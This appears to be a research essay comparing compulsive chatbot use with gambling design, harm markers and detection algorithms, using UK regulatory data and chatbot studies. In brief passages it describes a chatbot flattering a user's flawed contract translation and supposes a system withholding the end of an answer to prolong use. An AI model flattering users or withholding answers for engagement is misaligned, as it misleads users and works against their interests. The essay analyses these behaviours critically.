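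An almost-right answer from a chatbot doesn't always mean that the user is getting closer. Some users spend an evening asking for one small change and get a new error each time. A company could check from its records whether they are learning or just trying again. Suppose that the next attempt succeeds after 60 of every 100 almost-right answers, but after only 25 of every 100 plainly wrong ones. An almost-right answer then makes success more likely on the next attempt, and the user is right to try again. If the next attempt succeeds 25 times in 100 in both cases, an almost-right answer is as uninformative as a near miss on a slot machine. The company would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty, because easy tasks produce both more almost-right answers and more successes.

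Under Nevada's distinction, a model that tries to answer and falls short has produced an ordinary miss. If a company's system withheld the end of a complete answer to get the user to send another message, that would resemble Universal's second choice, which was made after the result was known. The hint in the goodbye experiment comes close to this. An evaluator could test for it by asking the same question with and without an instruction to give the full answer at once, and counting how often the normal reply left out something the user obviously needed.

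### Praise for a failed task

Flattery is in some ways the best parallel of the four, because praise can make a loss feel like a win, as a gambling machine's winning sounds do. Ruth asks the chatbot to check her translation of a contract. It doesn't notice that she reversed who owes whom money in one clause, and it calls her work "precise and elegant". She has lost an hour and will soon lose some of her client's trust, but the exchange felt like a success.

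Ruth is worse off than the gambler in one respect, because the chatbot doesn't show her what she has lost. A slot machine displays the player's credits, so a player who bets 75 credits and gets 30 back can see the loss. Ruth learns of an error only when the client writes, and by then she may not connect it with the chatbot.

The parallel fails in other ways. A loss disguised as a win has a definite size, whereas people can disagree about whether a poem or a piece of advice was good. A gambling machine also signals a win only when it pays something, while an agreeable chatbot may praise everything, and constant praise may soon mean little to the user. It is also unclear whether false success prolongs use, since a user who believes the job is done may close the window. Her mistake would be more likely to bring her back the next day with more work that she ought to have checked elsewhere.

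The sounds of gambling machines appear to make gamblers miscount their successes. Neither the *Science* study on people's preference for flattering chatbots nor the 3,000-person experiment on uncritical affirmation shows whether praise has the same effect.

A simple experiment could test whether a chatbot's praise makes people overestimate how well they did, and whether that keeps them going. Researchers could give people 20 tasks with answers that an expert can mark. Everyone would get identical help from a chatbot, but half would also see praise. Suppose that 8 of the 20 answers are correct. If people who saw no praise think they got 9 right and people who saw praise think they got 13, the praise has inflated their estimate by 4. The researchers should then offer everyone more tasks, to see whether the people with inflated estimates continue for longer or just leave happier.

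### An experiment on predictability

To find out whether unpredictable replies contribute to compulsive use, researchers would have to vary how much the quality of replies fluctuates while keeping the average quality the same. Otherwise, people might use one version more often just because its replies are better.

Interactive fiction would be a good setting, because a dull reply there does little damage, while a poor answer about medicine might. Before the experiment, a separate group of users would rate a large number of replies from 0 to 10, and the researchers would train a model to predict these ratings. During the experiment, the chatbot would write several candidate replies to each message, and the software would send the one whose predicted rating was closest to a target. Adult volunteers who had agreed to let reply quality vary would use the app for four weeks in one of three randomly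 assigned groups:

- **Steady.** Every reply has a target of 6.
- **Alternating.** Replies alternate between 8 and 4, and an icon shows which is coming next.
- **Unpredictable.** Each reply has an equal chance of being an 8 or a 4, with no icon.

All three groups have an average of 6. Uneven quality could prolong a conversation simply because people ask again when they get a bad reply, and the alternating group controls for this. The alternating and unpredictable groups get the same number of bad replies and differ only in whether participants can predict them. Some people in the alternating group will probably send a throwaway message to get past a 4, so the researchers should count such messages separately. They should also ask participants to rate a sample of the replies. If participants rate the mixture of 8s and 4s at an average of 5, the groups are not getting equally good replies,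 and the researchers would need to adjust the targets.

They would measure three things. The first is how many further messages people send, leaving out corrections and repeated requests. The second is failed attempts to stop. Participants would choose a finishing time each evening, and the app would record who was still writing 15 minutes after that time, without reminding anyone to stop. The next day it would ask those people whether they had changed their plans on purpose, since choosing to stay up for a good story isn't a failure of control. The third is regret. On randomly chosen days, the app would ask people how many minutes of the previous evening's use they would take back if they could.

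Measuring all this during normal use doesn't require withdrawing the rewards and counting what happens afterwards, so it avoids the weakness that Pisklak and colleagues found in their own method.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The unpredictable group sends more messages, but doesn't overrun or regret it more | Surprise makes the story more enjoyable, and the effect is on heavy use only |
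| The unpredictable group overruns and regrets it more than both other groups | Unpredictability contributes to compulsive use |
| The unpredictable and alternating groups overrun equally, and more than the steady group | Uneven quality prolongs use, whether or not people can predict it |
| The groups hardly differ | Predictability matters little, and abundance or attachment is a better place to look |

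The experiment would have to be large. If 20% of people in the alternating group and 25% in the unpredictable group overran on a given evening, the researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from that evening alone. Recording many evenings for each person would reduce that number, but a university would still struggle to recruit enough people, whereas a company with millions of users would not.

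All participants should also answer the adapted PGSI questions before they start. Most people who play slot machines don't become compulsive gamblers, and if unpredictable chatbot replies work the same way, the average user may show no effect. The researchers would need to recruit enough people who already find it hard to stop using chatbots, and plan in advance to analyze their results separately.

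## Does a long session indicate harm?

A company can measure how long people use a chatbot much more easily than whether they meant to use it that long. Session length is therefore an obvious measure to borrow from gambling, where people lose a predictable amount of money per hour on average.

### What an hour costs

The house edge is the average share of each stake that a machine keeps, or one minus the return to player. Suppose an online slot has an edge of 5% and a player stakes £1 a spin. If she spins every 2.5 seconds, she makes 1,440 spins an hour and loses £72 on average. If she spins every 5 seconds, she makes 720 spins an hour and loses £36 on average.

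In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* require each game to take at least 2.5 seconds on online slots and 5 seconds on most other online casino games. Since 2025, Britain has also capped the stake on online slots at £5, or £2 for players aged 18 to 24. The UK government's *Online Slots Stake Limit Impact Assessment* describes the aim as a theoretical cap on losses in a given period. On a slot with a 5% edge, the two rules together keep the average loss below £360 an hour, or £144 for the younger players.

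Even in gambling, time is a poor measure of harm unless you also know the stake. Someone who stakes 10p a spin at full speed loses an average of £7.20 an hour, while someone who stakes £5 a spin loses as much in 72 seconds. A regulator who looked only for long sessions would notice only the first player.

An hour with a chatbot has no such price. Whether it leaves a person worse off depends on what she got out of the conversation and what she would otherwise have done with the hour. An hour's session may save Ruth, the translator, a morning in the library if she has it at two in the afternoon, but at two in the morning she loses an hour of sleep. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) analysed 318 posts by Character.AI users who gave their age as 13 to 17. These teenagers described lost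 sleep, worse schoolwork and strained relationships, none of which a company can detect from a session's length.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) counts intensive and compulsive use separately in 185 reports of harm. Intensive use means use during most waking hours, or repeated sessions that last at least eight hours or overnight. Compulsive use means impaired control, plus either putting the chatbot before other activities or continuing despite recognised harm. Of 95 people who described their own experience, 14 reported intensive use and 20 reported compulsive use. Of 90 who described somebody else's, 28 reported intensive use and only 4 reported compulsive use. Onlookers can see how long someone uses a chatbot but may not see failed attempts to stop, and a company that records only session lengths has similarly limited information.

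Session length is also an unreliable guide to benefit. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) reports a trial in which 107 people talked to a goal-setting chatbot for an average of 21.9 minutes. The length of the conversation had almost no relationship to people's progress towards their goals (r = 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

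Researchers could ask people to keep diaries of their sleep, work and time with other people to find out what an extra hour of chatbot use replaces. A better method would be to take chatbots away from a randomly chosen half of a group and compare how the two halves spend their time.

### The 2021 slots rules

Britain has already tried to judge a reform partly by session length. By 31 October 2021, according to the law firm Wiggin, online operators had to remove four things from their slots:

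- spins faster than 2.5 seconds
- features that speed up play or give an illusion of control
- autoplay, which starts new spins without the player pressing anything
- winning sounds or images for losses disguised as wins.

The Gambling Commission also banned split-screen play and made operators show players how long they had been playing and how much they had won or lost. One foreseeable risk, which Schüll raised, was that people would play for longer.

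The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of online games design changes* (2023) used data from a sample of operators on more than 430 million sessions in the six months before the rules and the six months after. The average session became shorter, and the share lasting over an hour fell from 7.8% to 6.9%. The Commission said it was confident that session length had decreased. But multiplying these shares by the total number of sessions in each period shows that the number of sessions lasting over an hour rose.

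| Monthly average | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 32.6 million | 39.2 million | +20% |
| Sessions of an hour or less | 30.1 million | 36.5 million | +21% |
| Sessions over an hour | 2.54 million | 2.70 million | +6% |
| Share over an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% | −0.9 points |

The share of long sessions fell because short sessions increased faster. There were about 160,000 more long sessions a month after the rules than before. The Gambling Commission reports this 6.1% increase but treats the falling share as the main result.

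Neither figure shows whether individual players cut down. If thousands of newcomers each play for ten minutes, the share of long sessions falls although nobody has changed their habits. If a man who used to play for 90 minutes every evening now plays three 30-minute sessions an evening, his long sessions disappear, but he plays just as much. If the number of players grew by more than 6%, long sessions per player fell even though the total rose. To tell which of these happened, the Commission would have needed to track accounts instead of sessions.

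The other figures give the rules somewhat more support. The Gambling Commission's *Displacement to other games*, a chapter of the assessment, reports that total spins rose from 35.6 billion to 36.5 billion. Spins per session, however, fell from about 182 to 155. Players didn't make up for slower spins by betting more on each one, since the share of spins above £2 fell from 3.9% to 3.3%, and the share above £10 from 0.2% to 0.1%. Spins above £100 fell from 396,442 to 174,943, although some operators had voluntarily lowered their maximum stakes.

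Losses barely changed. The share of active accounts losing more than £50 a month fell from 26.7% to 26.6%, the share losing more than £200 fell from 10.3% to 10.0%, and the share losing more than £1,000 fell from 1.9% to 1.7%.

It is hard to say how much of this the rules caused, because the Gambling Commission introduced several measures at once, during the pandemic, and many operators had already made some of the changes voluntarily. The Commission also wanted to know whether people found it easier to play only as much as they intended, which is much closer to compulsive use than session length. Its surveys of about 2,000 adults found no significant change in players' ability to keep to the time they had planned. This is weak evidence that the rules failed to help, because the questions covered the previous twelve months, so some answers given after the reform were about play before it.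 The samples were also too small to examine people with high PGSI scores separately.

### When the definition of a session changes

The table combines more recent monthly data from the Gambling Commission's *Gambling business data on gambling to March 2026* (2026), which covers about 70% of the online market.

| Online slots | January–March 2025 | January–March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 171.6 million | 202.5 million | +18% |
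| Sessions over an hour | 10.1 million | 8.9 million | −12% |
| Share over an hour | 5.9% | 4.4% | −1.5 points |
| Average session | 17 minutes | 15 minutes | −2 minutes |
| Active accounts per month | 4.5 million | 4.8 million | +6% |
| Spins per active account per month | 1,717 | 1,739 | +1% |
| Loss per active account per month | £50.57 | £53.59 | +6% |

This time both the number and the share of long sessions fell. The previous quarter was similar, with long sessions down 16% on the year before, according to the Gambling Commission's *Market impact data on gambling behaviour* (2026). The stake limits came into force in April and May 2025, so they might explain the fall.

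But some operators had changed how they measure sessions, and the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) warns that this affects the comparison. Spins and losses don't depend on how sessions are measured. The average account made about as many spins as a year earlier and lost slightly more money, as you would expect if operators had divided the same amount of play into more sessions. Some players may really have given up very long sessions while others played more often, but the published totals can't show whether this happened.

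Total hours are also inconclusive. Multiplying the number of sessions by their average length gives 48.6 million hours in early 2025 and 50.6 million in early 2026. But the Commission rounds the averages to whole minutes, so total hours may have fallen slightly instead.

The Commission stopped publishing this series in May 2026. Grewal (2026), in *Closing the chapter on COVID*, explains that the series overlapped with other returns and that the Commission will expand a separate feed of data on customers' behaviour. That feed could be more useful if it follows the same customers over time.

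A chatbot company could unintentionally create the same illusion by shortening the period of inactivity that ends a session. Regulators who collect session data should therefore require any company that changes this rule to apply both the old and new versions to the same month of data, to show how much of any change in the session data comes from the rule.

### What OpenAI and MIT randomised

The best-known evidence linking time spent with a chatbot to loneliness comes from two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, a randomised trial and an analysis of ChatGPT's records. Commentators often confuse the two. For example, the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) attributes the link between daily use and loneliness to an analysis of over 40 million ChatGPT interactions, but the researchers found it among the 981 people who completed the trial.

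In the trial described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) with one of three types of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked). Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

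The random assignment supports the conclusion that design affects how long people spend with a chatbot. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. Those who chose their own topics also talked for longer than those who were given one.

The effects on well-being are harder to interpret. Fang and colleagues report that, for a given amount of use, both voice groups ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. However, adjusting for time weakens the randomisation, because the type of chatbot changed how long people talked. Six minutes a day was typical with the engaging voice but unusually long with text. Comparing two people who each spent six minutes therefore compares an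 ordinary voice user with an unusually keen text user, and that keenness could explain the difference in loneliness or dependence.

People who used the chatbot for longer were lonelier at the end, socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after adjustment for their earlier scores. But the amount of time was not randomised, so something else, such as a breakup in the second week, could have made a person both lonelier and more talkative. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that people who socialised less at the start went on to use the chatbot slightly more (r = −0.09). People who used it for longer also tended to have a larger decline in socialising (r = −0.22), but the amount of use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that decline.

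On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so either change could be due to the time of year. It recruited 2,539 people, and 61% of them didn't finish. The average participant used the chatbot for 5.32 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 27.65, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who chats for four hours a night.

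For the records study, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect emotional signs, such as affection towards the chatbot or seeking support. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who were among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day. They also surveyed 4,076 users and followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months. Emotional signs were more common among power users, but even most power users rarely or never showed a given sign, while a small minority showed it in more than half of their conversations. Very heavy use therefore often involved few emotional signs, and the average rates are typical of very few users.

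Long conversations can also look more emotional simply because they contain more messages. In the trial, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as showing a sign if any message in it did. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. The researchers ran a further analysis to adjust for this, and anyone who compares long and short sessions would have to do the same.

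### Longer studies and taking chatbots away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that the trial lacked. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty services.

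Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, a small effect that was still present two weeks after the ban ended. This group also met more people in person, while their working time didn't change significantly. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. AI use had therefore taken the place of at least some contact with other people, even though few had been using it for company.

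The effect of stopping on loneliness did not detectably vary with daily time spent using AI (β = 0.002), but people who had held an account for longer benefited more. If every hour of use did the same social harm, the heaviest users should have benefited most. However, participants estimated their own daily time, and errors in those estimates could hide a real relationship. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded some of the people who would have found it hardest to stop.

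*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for an average of a year. Intensive use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. People who were still using the chatbots intensively a year later had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But the researchers measured use, time with others and well-being in the same final survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to the chatbots. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants took part in that survey. The study's measure of intensity also covers more than time. Only one of its seven questions asks about daily minutes, and others ask, for instance, whether the person would be sorry if the chatbots disappeared.

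Use can also continue without harm, or do some good. In the trial reported in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster over a semester among students who had an AI well-being tool than among those who didn't. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises the result as no overall difference in loneliness. In a follow-up survey, 40 of 65 word-game players had carried on playing, while 14 of 65 chatbot users had carried on using the chatbot. An evaluator who treated continued use as a sign of addiction would therefore rate the word games as more addictive than the chatbot.

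### Better measures than session length

Two hypothetical users, Omar and Lena, each spend 14 hours a week with chatbots. Omar is writing a novel with one, mainly at weekends, while Lena talks to three companion chatbots in bed.

| In one week | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|
| Longest session | 3 hours | 40 minutes |
| Nights with use after 1 a.m. | 0 | 5 |
| Days on which use ran past the planned finish | 1 | 6 |
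| Times she or he deleted an app and reinstalled it | 0 | 2 |
| Hours on the most-used service | 14 | 5 |

A legal limit on continuous use would affect Omar but not Lena. The other measures would flag Lena, though each has its own problems.

**Use beyond a stated intention** has the best evidence, though it comes from social media. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) found that the gap between intended and actual session length predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (β = 0.76 against 0.36). Controlling for the gap reduced the effect of length to 0.18. Regret isn't the same as harm, but the result suggests that much of the apparent effect of long sessions comes from losing track of time or losing control.

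A chatbot could ask people how long they plan to use it, but asking every time would irritate them and might change what they do. *To Stop or Not to Stop* (2026) describes an attempt to predict people's intentions and behaviour on smartphones. The best models were off by an average of 1.5 points on a 10-point scale of intention and by 10 minutes of use. Errors that large would hide a short overrun, so a company would be safer asking people directly on a few randomly chosen days.

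Researchers could also ask people how much they enjoyed a conversation and how much they want another. In the trials reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 3,534 people used chatbots that had been adjusted to seek a relationship to varying degrees. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but increasingly intended to seek AI companionship in future. Wanting a chatbot more while enjoying it less is more worrying than having long sessions that are still enjoyable.

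Night use is a rough measure of lost sleep. One user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) admitted to talking to a character "when I should be asleep". A company should compare people's night use with their own earlier habits, because some people, such as nurses on night shifts, are normally awake at three in the morning. It should also separate people who keep chatting from the evening into the night, who may be staying up for the chatbot, from people who start after hours without using it, who may have woken up anyway and wanted company.

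**Failed attempts to stop** leave traces in a company's records, such as a reinstalled app or a cancelled subscription that the user soon renews. A new phone can also explain a reinstallation, so the company should look for repetition. Conversations that continue after a goodbye are another trace. British rules forbid gambling products to encourage customers to continue after they indicate that they want to stop, and a chatbot user indicates this by saying goodnight. If she regularly keeps sending messages for another half hour, the company could ask her whether she had meant to leave.

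**Total time across services** matters because each company sees only the time spent on its own service, which is at most five of Lena's 14 hours. With users' consent, researchers could adapt the kind of software that Zhao and colleagues used to block AI services so that it records time on them instead. They would need phone records as well as browser records, and they would have to count active use rather than time with a window open. If Ruth has a chatbot open for five hours and asks it 60 questions, counting at most two minutes per question gives no more than two hours of use.

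Without such a total, a company could easily misread the effect of its own limits. If Lena's favourite app cut her off after half an hour and she moved to the other two, the company's records would show an improvement, but she would get no more sleep.

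## Can usage records identify people in trouble?

No single measure would reliably separate Lena from Omar, so a company would need to combine several. Gambling operators already do this with account data. They look for markers of harm, which are usage patterns statistically linked to harm, and use an algorithm to combine them into a risk score for each customer.

### What gambling operators look for

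Many markers are transaction patterns that suggest a symptom of compulsive gambling. An operator can't observe a customer's wish to win money back, but it can count her deposits. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) describes two studies that treated customers as chasing losses if they made three deposits within 12 hours, or deposited again less than an hour after a bet. Other markers include late-night betting, failed deposits, sessions that end with an empty account, and cancelled withdrawals, where a customer asks for her winnings and then changes her mind.

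Five large operators in Britain agreed on nine markers, including 20 or more deposits in 28 days and a deposit 2.5 times the customer's average over the past six months. Each marker scores from 0 to 3, and a total of 8 or more leads to an intervention. The range and cut-off match the PGSI's, but the PGSI relies on gamblers' own reports, so the two scores can differ.

Much of the early research used records from bwin, an online betting company. Braverman and colleagues found that customers who excluded themselves because of gambling problems had bet often and intensively in their first month, with stakes that rose and varied widely. Haeusler analysed the payments of 2,696 bwin customers and found that self-exclusion was more common among those who made large and frequent deposits, cancelled withdrawals or paid by smartphone. McAuliffe and colleagues later applied the nine markers to bwin bettors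 from 2005–2007 and 2015–2017. On an average day, fewer than 1% scored high enough for an intervention. The highest scorers tended to be among the top few per cent by number of bets or money staked, so the system may largely have been finding heavy gamblers.

### What the algorithms learn to predict

An algorithm learns from examples, so somebody has to label past customers as having a problem or not. *Duty of care, data science, and gambling harm* (Marionneau, Ristolainen and Roukka, 2025) reviewed 31 academic studies. Twelve took the label from a questionnaire such as the PGSI, five used self-exclusion, and most of the others grouped customers who behaved alike. Braverman and Shaffer (2012) used account closure as the label.

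Self-exclusion is a poor proxy for harm, although it is convenient because operators already record it. Most people with gambling problems never exclude themselves, and many of the people who exclude themselves have other reasons. In *Exploring the Users’ Perspective of the Nationwide Self-Exclusion Service for Gambling Disorder*, a Swedish interview study, these included showing others a willingness to quit. Catania and Griffiths found that about half of customers who chose a six-month exclusion had registered less than a week earlier, and almost a fifth had gambled for less than a day, which leaves an algorithm very little behaviour to learn from.

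Suppose 300 of 10,000 customers are in trouble, and 30 of them exclude themselves, as do 70 customers who have no problem. An algorithm that predicted self-exclusion perfectly would flag those 100 people. It would be wrong about 70 of them and miss 270 of the 300 in trouble, but its makers could still report a perfect result. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers* avoids this difficulty because it aims only to predict self-exclusion, so that operators can offer it sooner to customers who may want it.

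PGSI scores are a better label, although they cover the past year, so the algorithm is trained to recognise harm that has already happened. Monthly totals can also be misleading. Among the 945 online casino customers in Auer and Griffiths's 2022 study, those who scored 8 or more on the PGSI had gambled on fewer days in the past month than the others (5.8 against 8.3) and deposited less (€432 against €631), probably because 46% of them had taken a break from the site, compared with 12% of the others. On the days they did gamble, they lost an average of €68, while the others gained €4. Ruth's records might look similar, because her weekly total falls each time she deletes the app.

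### How accurate the algorithms are

Companies advertise systems that are 80%, 87% or over 90% accurate, according to Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling*. Accuracy is the share of all customers whom the system classifies correctly. If 10% of customers have a problem, a system that never flags anybody is 90% accurate. Three other figures are more useful:

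- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the problem whom the system flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the problem whom it leaves alone.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who have the problem.

Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the chance that a randomly chosen problem gambler gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other customer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't depend on how rare the problem is, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. Of the 18 studies for which Marionneau and colleagues thought it relevant, only three reported a version that takes precision into account.

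A recent study of a North American gambling site shows how much these figures can differ. Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, studied 963 customers, 168 of whom scored 8 or more on the PGSI. They trained five algorithms on 80% of the customers and tested them on the rest. Logistic regression, the simplest method, had the highest AUC, at 0.789. Its other results imply that it found 15 of the 29 problem gamblers in the test group and wrongly flagged 50 other people, a precision of 23%. Its accuracy was only 67%, compared with 83% for another algorithm that found just one of the 29.

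Asking customers how satisfied they are with their gambling may improve predictions of problem gambling more than collecting records for longer. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, linked the accounts of 1,470 Australian customers to a survey. Six months of records predicted PGSI scores about as well as 30 days did. Adding customers' answers about satisfaction raised the AUC from 0.752 to 0.837. Across the models, a third to a half of the people flagged were at high risk.

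Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of how hypothetical detection systems performed. The systems that participants judged good enough for real use had an average sensitivity of about 74% and specificity of about 69%. Most published systems didn't reach these levels. But by design, the charts didn't show how common gambling problems are, so participants couldn't tell how many of the people flagged would be false alarms.

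### Bank records and financial risk assessments

A gambling operator can see how much a customer loses but not how much she can afford to lose. *The association between gambling and financial, social and health outcomes in big financial data* (Muggleton, Parpart and colleagues, 2021) used anonymous records from a British bank, covering up to 6.5 million people over up to seven years. People who spent a larger share of their income on gambling had more financial distress and were more likely to become unemployed later. Those who spent the largest shares also had substantially higher mortality. These associations don't show that gambling caused the harm, since other troubles may lead people to gamble, but measuring these outcomes doesn't rely on people admitting to a problem.

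In July 2026, Britain's Gambling Commission decided to give operators some financial information about their biggest spenders. Under the plan described in *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), an operator must ask a credit reference agency for an assessment when a customer's net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) pass a threshold.

| Stage | Aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
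|---|---|---|
| First, for the largest operators | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The operator learns the customer's overall risk and whether she has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan. It then decides how to respond, such as by sending her less marketing or helping her set a deposit limit. In the final stage, fewer than 3% of accounts would need an assessment. Agencies in the pilot could assess 97% of the accounts above the thresholds without asking for documents. In the early stages, the Commission won't punish operators for failing to act on an assessment. As of July, it had not set a start date.

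The Betting and Gaming Council, the operators' trade body, says the Commission hasn't shown that the data are reliable enough for decisions about individuals. It also complains that no full evaluation of the pilot has been published (Irwin Mitchell, *Gambling Commission to Introduce Financial Risk Assessments for High-Spending Customers*). Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, replies for the Commission that when agencies disagree, the most likely error is understating a customer's difficulties. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it without the evaluation. The Commission's best argument is that the pilot found customers in arrears whom operators' own systems had missed, as its executive director Tim Miller said in Macedo (2026), *Tim Miller flags 'disconnect' between regulator and sector on FRAs*.

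Others think the plan doesn't go far enough. *Gambling financial risk assessments are good* (Heffron, 2026) argues for lower thresholds and for having banks check what share of people's income goes on gambling. A 30-year-old who earns £1,500 a month and steadily loses £900 of it would not reach even the final thresholds. *Balancing harm prevention and liberty preservation when implementing financial risk assessments* (Heirene and Newall, 2026) uses bank data to estimate where the thresholds should be, but describes its figures as provisional because the sample doesn't represent gamblers in general.

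### What a chatbot company can see

Chatbot companies have good records of when and how often people use their products, but few records of money.

| Gambling marker | Nearest chatbot equivalent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated deposits in one session | Repeated purchases of messages or images | Exists only on apps that sell them |
| Depositing again after a loss | None | There is nothing to win back |
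| Cancelled withdrawal | Opening the account deletion screen, then backing out | The user may only want to save her chats |
| Late-night betting | Late-night messages | Some people work nights |
| Breaks from gambling | Deleting and reinstalling the app | The user may have a new phone |
| Messages to customer support | Everything the user tells the chatbot | Very private and easy to misread |

In Auer and Griffiths's 2026 study, an algorithm that used only behaviour did as well as one that also used the amounts people bet, deposited and lost. This doesn't show that a chatbot company could manage without money data, because "behaviour" included the number of deposits, which averaged 34 a month for problem gamblers and 14 for the others. A chatbot company could count days of use but not deposits, and the number of days on which people gambled barely differed between the two groups, at 16 and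 15. The comparison also needs repeating, because the researchers report that adding the amounts made the model fit worse. Extra information can't worsen this kind of model's best fit to the data used to fit it.

The content of conversations could make up for some of this. Ruth may tell her chatbot at three in the morning that she promised herself to stop at eleven, and slot machine records contain no such statements. But she could also be translating a novel in which a character says this, and role-players often write such lines for their characters. And the Reddit users who stayed up asking questions might never write anything emotional.

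### OpenAI's estimate

The best-known figure from a company comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. For this estimate, it wrote a guide that distinguishes healthy use from patterns such as attachment at the expense of relationships or obligations, consulted outside experts on its definitions, and looked for these patterns in real conversations.

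ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The update has no new estimate of the share, but if it was still 0.15%, that is about 1.35 million people. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) put companionship and role-play together at under 0.5% of conversations with Claude, but this figure counts conversations instead of people and includes harmless ones.

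OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change figures for such rare events, and that its system has to tolerate some false positives to find enough real cases. The company has published neither the system's sensitivity nor its precision. Suppose the 0.15% is the share of users flagged, and the system catches 80% of those affected. If it wrongly flags one unaffected user in 1,000, only about 0.06% of users are affected. If it wrongly flags one in 10,000, the true share is about 0.18%, roughly three times as high.

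The estimate also covers only one week, so the share of people who show these signs at some point in a year could be much higher. It measures emotional dependence rather than compulsive use, so Ruth might have counted in the autumn, when she still went to bed on time, and someone who compulsively asks for facts would not count.

### Most alarms would be false

A hypothetical chatbot has a million users, of whom 0.5% use it compulsively. A detector has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is better than the gambling systems above.

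| | Affected | Unaffected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 49,750 | 53,750 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 945,250 | 946,250 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 7% of the people flagged have the problem. Among online casino and slots players, 15.8% of whom have gambling disorder according to the *Lancet* commission, about 75% of the people the same detector flagged would have the disorder. With the sensitivity and specificity that the Canadian gamblers found acceptable, only about 1% of the chatbot users flagged would have the problem. For half of the flagged chatbot users to have it, the detector would need a specificity of 99.6%.

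Running the detector every week would produce more false flags. If its mistakes were random each week, it would wrongly flag 40% of unaffected users at least once in ten weeks. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag many of the same people repeatedly, such as night-shift workers.

At a precision of 7%, 93% of flagged users don't need a response, so any response has to be acceptable to them. The company could stop sending a flagged user notifications and offers, or ask her privately whether she is happy with how she uses the chatbot. It should not lock her account, tell her that she is addicted or contact her family. OpenAI said in February that it would let adults choose a trusted contact to notify when they may need support. Many people would accept false alarms about suicide risk for a chance to save a life, but nearly 50,000 mistaken messages to friends and relatives about compulsive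 use would be hard to defend.

If a response such as a neutral goodbye does unaffected users no harm, the company has no reason to limit it to the people a detector picks out. Detection is more useful for measures such as a short questionnaire, which would be annoying if sent to a million people but tolerable if sent to 50,000.

A questionnaire could also serve as a second test, much as British operators will check spending first and credit records afterwards. If all 53,750 flagged people answered one that was as accurate as the detector, and its errors were unrelated to the detector's, it would pick out 3,200 of the affected users and about 2,490 others. That would raise the precision to 56%, but the two steps together would miss 1,800 of the 5,000 affected users. Many people would also ignore the questions, and some would lie. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues, whose best models were nearly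 as precise, advise gambling operators to offer proportionate support and not to label customers as problem gamblers.

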